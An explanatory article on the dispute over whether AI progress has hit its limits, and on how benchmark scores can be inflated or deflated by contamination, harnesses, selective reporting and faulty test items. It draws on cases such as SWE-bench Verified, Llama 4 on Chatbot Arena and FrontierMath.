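# Can anyone test whether AI has hit its limits? Claims about AI progress and the benchmarks behind them

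## What exactly is claimed when people say AI has hit its limits, or that it has not?

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training. Its developers feed a large neural network huge amounts of text, code and images, and adjust the numbers inside it (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Most of the models in this dispute are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict the next word of existing text, a stage called pre-training, and then to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

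Since at least 2022, people have argued about whether AI models are running out of room to improve. The limits claim is that improvement in AI capability has stopped or slowed greatly, or soon must. The rapid-progress claim is that capability is improving at least as fast as before. Both sides cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known one, consists of bug reports and similar requests from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass, and its score is the share of tasks it gets right.

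To test a model on a benchmark, someone has to write the prompt, choose the software and tools, and set limits on time and compute. This setup is called the harness. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a score measures the model and the harness together.

A test result is reproducible if an outsider can run the test again, on the same model version and with the same tasks, scoring rule and harness, and get about the same score. It is opaque to the extent that the developer withholds any of these things. An opaque result may be true, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, described a small test in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, a short story in which a thirsty person with a bad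 cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and can't smell the mixture. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus printed the prompt, but a proper rerun also needs the same version of GPT-3 and the same settings for randomness. Even then, one bad answer doesn't show how often the model goes wrong.

### The wall, from 2022 to 2026

Marcus's essay criticized scaling, the practice of building models with ever more data and compute in the expectation that they will keep getting better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and collaborators at OpenAI had described "scaling laws", regularities that link the size of a training run to how well the finished model predicts text. Marcus objected that these were only observations, like Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also thought that predicting words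 was a poor measure of comprehension. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", pointing to research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

A year later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter has since cited that timing as evidence against the essay's title, because GPT-4 was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns".

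In November 2024 the doubts came from inside the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that progress was slowing. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" on 14 November and did not elaborate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said of human-level AI that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

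Later results don't fully support either side. Sutskever was talking about pre-training, and OpenAI had already shown another route with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model uses extra compute when it answers (inference-time compute), on top of the compute used to train it. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, shows that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing code, then rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. So the models got much better, at least at fixing code, and Sutskever may still have been right about pre-training.

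In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 researchers. Of these, 76% thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* defined as machines that learn as effectively as humans or better. Live Science presented the question as one about language models, but AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general. Two thirds of the respondents came from universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, so at most a third could have worked at the companies that build frontier models.

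The 76% isn't evidence of a plateau, though people like to cite it as such, because a researcher can expect models to improve for another decade without reaching AGI. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, did comment on the pace of progress. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling "have been incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. That would put the wall at least a year after Marcus first saw signs of it. Some respondents also mentioned GPT-5 as a model that had never appeared, but OpenAI released it five months later.

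GPT-5 then disappointed a lot of people. Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that "the tech really isn't getting better", while granting that GPT-5 scored higher on the industry's benchmarks. Marcus also granted the higher scores, but told The New Yorker that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful than the 2024 ones. Looking back over 2025, Stanford HAI concluded that AI capability "is not plateauing" and was accelerating, though it also warned, in its chapter on technical performance, of growing doubts about how reliable the benchmarks are.

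The latest example is the 10 November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired this year's panel of 12. The panel's own wording is more careful than the press account in Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. In the first of its 12 key takeaways, reprinted in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the last five years. But it says scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", and that the leading edge of the field has moved to models that reason and to compute used while a model answers. According to Constantin, developers are short of good unused data, and computing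 for a frontier model has become too expensive. The panel therefore looks for the next gains in better algorithms and in smaller models that reason for longer.

The first takeaway was rarely mentioned in the same sentence as the twelfth, in which the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. The panel does not say in any of the takeaways that AI is slowing down, though a reader who knows only the headline would guess that it thinks so. It thinks that one way of making progress is getting harder and that developers are moving to another. Less than a month after publication, it is too early to check that against events.

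### The other side, late in 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has only recently come to hold the strong form of the rapid-progress claim. At the start of the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. In his view, automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He argues partly from what has happened in "verifiable domains", subjects such as mathematics where a computer can check an answer, and partly from signs that AI already speeds up AI research, including an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

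The claim that AI progress is speeding up now is about the present, so someone with the right data could check it today. The claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is a forecast, and it depends on whether AI's success in subjects with checkable answers carries over to other subjects.

Many people expect rapid AI progress without expecting runaway self-improvement. The technologist Ramez Naam, a declared sceptic about runaway self-improvement, calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Yet he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", which puts him on the rapid-progress side, or close to it. So are the two guests in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), neither of whom thinks AI has hit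 a wall. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI more competent than any human expert, at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters of the past 18 months expected too little progress, which helps to explain why these people now argue about how fast the speed-up will be.

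### Four versions of the limits claim

Between them, Marcus in 2022, Sutskever in 2024, the AAAI respondents and the disappointed users of GPT-5 made four different claims about AI's limits, each with its own opposite.

| Version | What the limits side asserts | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger training runs bring smaller gains | Larger runs still pay off as earlier runs predict |
| Stagnation | The best models no longer improve, or barely do | The best models improve as fast as before, or faster |
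| Ceiling | The present method can never do some named thing | The present method, taken further, will do it |
| Usefulness | Gains on tests do not reach real work | Real work improves along with the scores |

The scaling version is the easiest to get wrong, because the scaling laws have diminishing returns built into them. The usual form is

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), C is the compute that went into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 improves to 2.67, and after another tenfold increase to 2.38. The second step cost ten times as much as the first and gained less, 0.29 against 0.33, and the law held exactly.

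Smaller gains alone are therefore not evidence against scaling. Evidence of a wall would be a run whose loss is clearly worse than the loss extrapolated from smaller runs of the same recipe. A series of very large runs that land on the predicted curve would count against the claim that scaling has hit a wall. To check, an outsider needs the compute, data and loss for several runs, which companies have stopped publishing. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, which has kept rising, but they don't have the loss figures to plot against it.

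The AI100 panel's claim about constraints is slightly different. If good data runs out or compute gets too expensive, nobody will train the larger model, even though the scaling law may be correct about it. Testing this claim requires figures on the supply of text and the price of chips, and benchmark scores are of little use.

A single new model refutes the bare claim of stagnation if it beats every older one in the same harness, on tasks that were not in its training data. Testing the softer claim, that AI is improving "much more slowly", requires a series of dated scores and an earlier rate to compare them with. The large rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified is strong evidence against stagnation in coding during 2025, but not during 2026. Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it is saturated, and scores stay flat even if models keep improving. Flat scores count against the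 rapid-progress claim only if they last for several generations of models on a benchmark where the top scores are still well below the maximum. Even then, they are evidence only about models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

A single success also refutes the ceiling version, and no number of failures can prove it. The claim can be tested only if it names the task and the method beforehand. Marcus came close to doing this in 2022 with NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every game, so players can't rely on memorising the map. In a competition at the end of 2021, a program that worked by manipulating symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. "Deep learning will never play NetHack well" would be a good ceiling claim, and easy to test with a fresh set of dungeons, a target score and access to the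 model. Erdil has made a similar claim in the other direction, predicting that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop. A claim about "AGI" is much worse, because there is no agreed test for it.

People can also disagree about which method a system uses. Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation. Present-day models often write and run a small program in the middle of a task, and a running program manipulates symbols. Unless the two sides agree in advance how to classify such a model, one can credit its success to deep learning and the other to Marcus's hybrid approach.

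Of the four claims, the one about usefulness comes closest to what most people care about. It would count against this claim if, in a fair comparison, similar people doing similar jobs got measurably more or better work done with this year's model than with last year's. If anyone has that data, employers do. The public substitutes are crude. The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", and according to Constantin it found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. But a company can get better work out of a better model and still lose money on its data centres. Stanford HAI's finding that 88% of organisations had adopted AI is no better as evidence for the other side, because an organisation can adopt a tool without gaining from it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) takes a more direct approach by comparing forecasts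 with data from inside OpenAI and Google.

A person can accept one version of the claim and reject another. After Patel's essay, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job where he used AI all day. Jim had one, and he saw nothing like what the essay described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Patel therefore accepts a good part of the usefulness version, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030.

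### Changing versions in mid-argument

Debaters cause confusion when they switch between versions of the claim without saying so. Marcus's 2022 essay contained at least two. It suggested that scaling might already be running into limits, which is the scaling version of the claim, tied to a particular time. It also described deep learning as "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need, which is a ceiling claim. GPT-4 cast doubt on the first but not the second. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", which fairly describes the second claim but leaves out the first. When GPT-5 came out with better scores, he complained to The New Yorker about its usefulness instead.

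None of this is necessarily dishonest, since all three positions could be true at once and Marcus has held some of them for years. But someone who had bet against "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 would have trouble showing that they had won. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this habit a "neverending shell game" in which AI does something dramatic, the sceptic says that no one ever denied it could, and then names a new feat that would really change his mind.

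Optimists can avoid being proved wrong in the same way. When Altman said "There is no wall," he didn't specify which wall he meant. If he meant that pre-training would keep improving models as much as it used to, the coding scores of 2025 don't confirm it, since reasoning models could also explain the gains. If he meant only that models would get better somehow, almost any new release would have proved him right. Patel's forecast is easier to prove wrong because it has a date. Even so, it covers "every field," so someone will have to choose the fields and the tests before 2030.

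## How much of a published benchmark score can an outsider check?

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it published a score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects the results, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of trouble with its test infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would score between 67% and 71% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. This uncertainty is small, and anyone can allow for it because the number of tasks is public.

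An outsider repeating such a test has to match what the developer did at seven steps, and has less information than the developer at most of them.

| Step | What the tester decides | What an independent rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which tasks to run, from which edition | The tasks and answers, with a list of any left out |
| Model version | Which build of the model to test | A dated version name and access to that version |
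| Harness | Prompts, tools and the software that operates the model | The code, or a full description of it |
| Attempts | How many tries per task, and how to combine them | The number of tries and the rule for combining them |
| Computing budget | How long the model may work | The limits on time and length, and the reasoning setting |
| Grader | How to decide whether an answer is right | The grading code and, if a second model grades, its version and prompt |
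| Publication | Which results to announce | A list of all runs, including unannounced ones |

The harness matters most when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task on 30% of its tries, and the tester allows four independent tries and counts any success, its chance of passing rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

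An outsider can test the right model and still get a different score from the published one. Anyone can download a model whose developer has released the weights, but testers often rent access to it from a hosting company instead. Epoch AI got different scores for the same model from different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. In one case, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the host, so three supposedly different levels of effort all performed the same.

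An outsider with enough time and money can often reconstruct the first six steps, or at least make reasonable choices of their own. They can't reconstruct the seventh, because only the developer knows what it ran but didn't announce.

### Is benchmarking opaque?

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public test results from leaderboards, company reports and other sources. By June 2026 they had 213 results on 118 benchmarks for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 186 of those results (87%) came from third parties. The common complaint that AI companies grade their own models and everyone else has to believe them is therefore mostly wrong for GPT-5.

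But 202 of the 213 records (95%) lacked at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and the maximum length of its output. Three organisations also reported different scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance alone can't produce a gap of 14 points on 500 problems. The testers may have run GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, but a reader can't tell from records that omit the settings.

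The 95% sounds worse than it is, at least for simple tests. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. Epoch AI also found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers report match independent runs, which is good evidence that companies don't routinely make up their numbers. The problem is more serious for agents, because the setup affects the score so much. Reuel and colleagues found that no record of an agentic test in their collection included an evaluation plan or stated the limits on the agent's run.

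GPT-5 is also an unusually well-tested model. Outside tests are common across the whole collection of about 102,000 results, but 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, 94 of 181 sets differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues chose.

Some of those disagreements may be errors in the collection. In one of its examples, one organisation reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reports 61.8% on the same benchmark. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may well have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues warn that their matching of names can go wrong and that their collection is incomplete.

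Developers' own reports have gaps too, which differ by company. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At least one report met each of 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, and none met the other seven. No report gave a sample question from a test, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. For any single test, Google DeepMind's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

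All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues picked them because they were among the most detailed available. Companies also have a good reason to keep questions about weapons secret. Ordinary maths or coding scores are probably easier to check. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) rate the reproducibility of capability benchmarks as moderate and that of safety evaluations as low.

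An outsider can therefore usually test a released model, but often can't repeat the exact test behind the company's number. Independent tests are more useful for the argument over AI's limits, because one tester who runs every model in the same way can see whether the newer models do better without needing the companies' harnesses.

### What companies choose to announce

Most people, though, read launch announcements rather than independent leaderboards, and in those announcements the developer picks the tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics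 competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%.

A handful of benchmarks recur in many announcements, and those are the ones people quote, so the 63.2% doesn't mean that 63.2% of comparisons are impossible. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents, where companies often report more tests. But developers choose which benchmarks to report, so one that ran 30 and improved on 20 can announce only those 20. Some developers also reported their own models' scores on benchmarks they had wholly or partly created. There were 36 of these, and OpenAI alone had created 10.

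Developers seem willing to keep using benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that estimate.

### How a score rises while ability stays the same

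Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on code from the same open-source projects that supply the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its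 reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points out of 100 to the model's score.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some of the tasks. Gemini reproduced details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's identification number.

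OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development, but its evidence doesn't establish that. It didn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can work out how much of the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months came from memory. OpenAI also had a motive for retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's model held the record. Still, it published examples that count against its own model as well as the others.

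An outsider can run this kind of questioning on any released model and prove that contamination exists. Ruling contamination out would take a search of the training data, because a model may benefit from something it has seen without being able to recite it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

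Tuning to a test can raise a score without any leaked questions. A developer changes the model, runs the benchmark and keeps the change if the score goes up. After hundreds of rounds, the model is fitted to the peculiarities of that benchmark.

The simplest route is to test many variants and publish the best. Take a model that would get 80% of all possible questions of some kind right, and test it on 500 of them. The standard error, the typical distance between its score and its true ability, is

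√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. Now let the developer test 27 variants that are all exactly as good as each other. Some will be lucky. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about two standard errors above the middle, so the developer can expect to announce nearly 84%, although none of the variants is better than 80%.

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the expected excess. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected excess is 3.6 × √0.5, or about 2.5 points, which is still enough to turn a tie with a competitor into a lead.

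An independent rerun may not reveal that luck inflated the winner's score. Part of that luck is that these 500 questions happen to suit the winner. They will suit it just as well when an outsider runs them, so the outsider will get about the same inflated score and confirm it. A rerun on the same questions also misses contamination, which, like this kind of luck, shows up only on fresh questions.

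### Llama 4 and the 27 variants

The number 27 comes from a real dispute involving Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena. The site shows users two anonymous answers to a prompt, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a rating for each model. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417, which put it second on the site. Meta stated in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

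LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta said it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to software that still needed fixing.

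A few weeks later Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that LMArena had let a few large developers test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta, it found, had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis as factually wrong. It also said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a developer who submits fewer isn't being treated unfairly. Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

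Meta attached the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 to the name of the downloadable model, which was worse at winning votes. This was probably a bigger problem than the best-of-27 effect, because luck among equally good variants doesn't move a model 30 places. Outsiders found the mismatch within days because they could download and test the model.

### FrontierMath and the missing disclosure

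FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and mostly keeps secret, so that models can't learn the answers. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

In January a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

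Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a reserved set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Besiroglu had written as if that set already existed. Epoch AI also conceded that the agreement had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

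Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The better critics on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI could run the problems as often as it liked while developing a model. They argued that this amounts to tuning to the test and that a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule it out, but they didn't accuse OpenAI of training on the answers.

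Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the model's release, and found a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. OpenAI's December results had included a score of 25%, but according to an article carried by BusinessGhana, they also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The model that scored 25% had used more computing power than the one released to customers. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness or a different selection of problems.

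None of this suggests that OpenAI faked the result. A model that had memorised the answers should do well even with little computing power, so the 10% is, if anything, weak evidence against memorisation. But OpenAI got the 25% with a combination of model and computing power that no customer could buy, and most people heard only that number. Anyone who compared the 25% with the scores of models on sale would have overestimated the progress made by December 2024.

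### When the score is too low

Tests can make a model look worse than it is, although sceptics are right to raise contamination and selective reporting. After auditing the 350 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected 135, removed 12 (42% in total) and released a second version in June 2026. Scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Mistakes in one of the field's most closely watched tests had therefore been lowering models' scores for a year and a half.

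OpenAI's other reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified was that some of its tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematics library, but its tests check whether three have been fixed.

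About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that knows only what the task descriptions tell it would therefore score at most about 84%, or a little higher if it guesses some of the hidden requirements. OpenAI's figure of 80.9% for the best model in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's AI Index, in which the best score rises from 60% to near 100% in a year. The two figures may cover different dates or be counted differently. The rise from 60% to about 81% is safer to cite as evidence of progress in coding, and any score close to 100% on this benchmark is a reason to suspect that the model has seen the answers.

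A test's format can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report on o3, that model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so someone who read only the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to pick out every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version could no longer show a difference between the models.

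Technical failures can also lower a score. If a host cuts off answers after a certain length, a model that reasons at length loses marks on questions it was about to get right. On GPQA Diamond, the larger version of gpt-oss needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and some hosts allow fewer. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one that most testers use. MiniMax has a stake in its own interface, but Epoch AI also regards faults in the connection to a model as the biggest source of errors in evaluations.

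### Which side the errors help

An error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the trend. If contamination adds five points to the scores of both last year's best model and this year's, both scores are wrong but the difference between them is right. An error favors one side of the debate only if it grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

| Error | Effect on the score | Claim it helps, and when |
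|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Rapid progress, if newer models have seen more of the test |
| Best of many variants | Too high | Rapid progress, if developers try more variants than they used to |
| A harness built for the newest model | Too high for that model | Rapid progress, if people compare it with older models in plainer harnesses |
| Choice of benchmarks to announce | Weak results stay out of sight | Rapid progress |
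| Faulty questions | Too low | Limits, mostly when the best models are near the highest score they can reach |
| Too small a computing budget | Too low | Limits, if newer models need longer to answer |
| Faults in the hosting of new models | Too low | Limits, until the hosts fix them |

Contamination usually grows over time. A benchmark from 2023 can't be in the training data of a model from 2022, but by 2026 its questions and solutions may be all over the internet, so gains on old public benchmarks are the weakest evidence for rapid progress. Hosting faults are worst in the first weeks after a release, when people also write articles about whether the new model is a disappointment.

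A weak harness is harder to classify because it lowers scores, which should help the limits claim, but can also exaggerate progress. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models. If every model is tested with the same basic harness, last year's model may score ten points lower than it would with good tools, and this year's only three points lower, which makes the improvement look seven points larger. Testing every model with the best available harness avoids this, but then part of the measured improvement comes from the harness.

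Faulty tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, while memorisation raised them by an amount that nobody has measured. The best score rose by six points in the six months before February 2026. Because of these errors, that rise can't show whether progress slowed, as a sceptic might argue, or whether AI got better at programming at all. Answering either question requires another test.

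## Can the same results show both a plateau and exponential growth?

Suppose someone builds that better test, with no faulty or leaked questions, and runs each year's best model on it. The results below are made up, but they are about as clean as such evidence could get.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Right answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 7 |
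| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 15 |

A sceptic can call these results a plateau because the gain in points halves every year, while an optimist can call them exponential growth because the number of right answers per mistake more than doubles every year. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which column measures progress, and running more models on the same test won't settle that.

### Ranking models and measuring the gaps between them

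The finishing order of a race is a ranking, or "ordinal", scale. It shows who beat whom, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or ten minutes. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Minutes start from a true zero, so 20 minutes is twice as long as 10.

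Saying that AI is "slowing" or "accelerating" means comparing the size of this year's improvement with last year's, which requires an interval scale. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so measuring it also requires a true zero.

Testing the claim that no newer model is better requires only a ranking. In the table, the year 4 model beats the year 3 model on both score and right answers per mistake, and it would also win on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A single higher score by a newer model on a sound test therefore refutes the claim, whichever scale the two sides prefer.

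### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole history of language models, because the old tests are saturated and the early models score near zero on the new ones. Comparing scores across benchmarks is like comparing pupils who sat different exams, where 70% on a hard paper may be a better result than 85% on an easy one.

Item response theory is the usual solution. It gives every pupil a number for ability and every question, or "item", a number for difficulty, both on the same scale. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% for much easier questions and 0% for much harder ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the pupils' actual answers. Chess ratings work in nearly the same way, with an opponent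 in place of the question.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI by treating each benchmark as one big question and each model's score as its chance of getting it right. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The equation is

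score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a slightly better model suddenly passes most of them. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, such a test is very sensitive, but only to models close to its own difficulty.

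To get from a score back to a capability, one solves the equation for C − D. With a slope of 1, this gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

Take three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark:

- 27% gives ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1
- 50% gives ln(0.50 / 0.50), which is 0
- 88% gives ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2

So the model that scores 50% is one unit better than the model that scores 27%, and the model that scores 88% is two units better than the one that scores 50%. Another one-unit improvement would raise the score only from 88% to about 95%.

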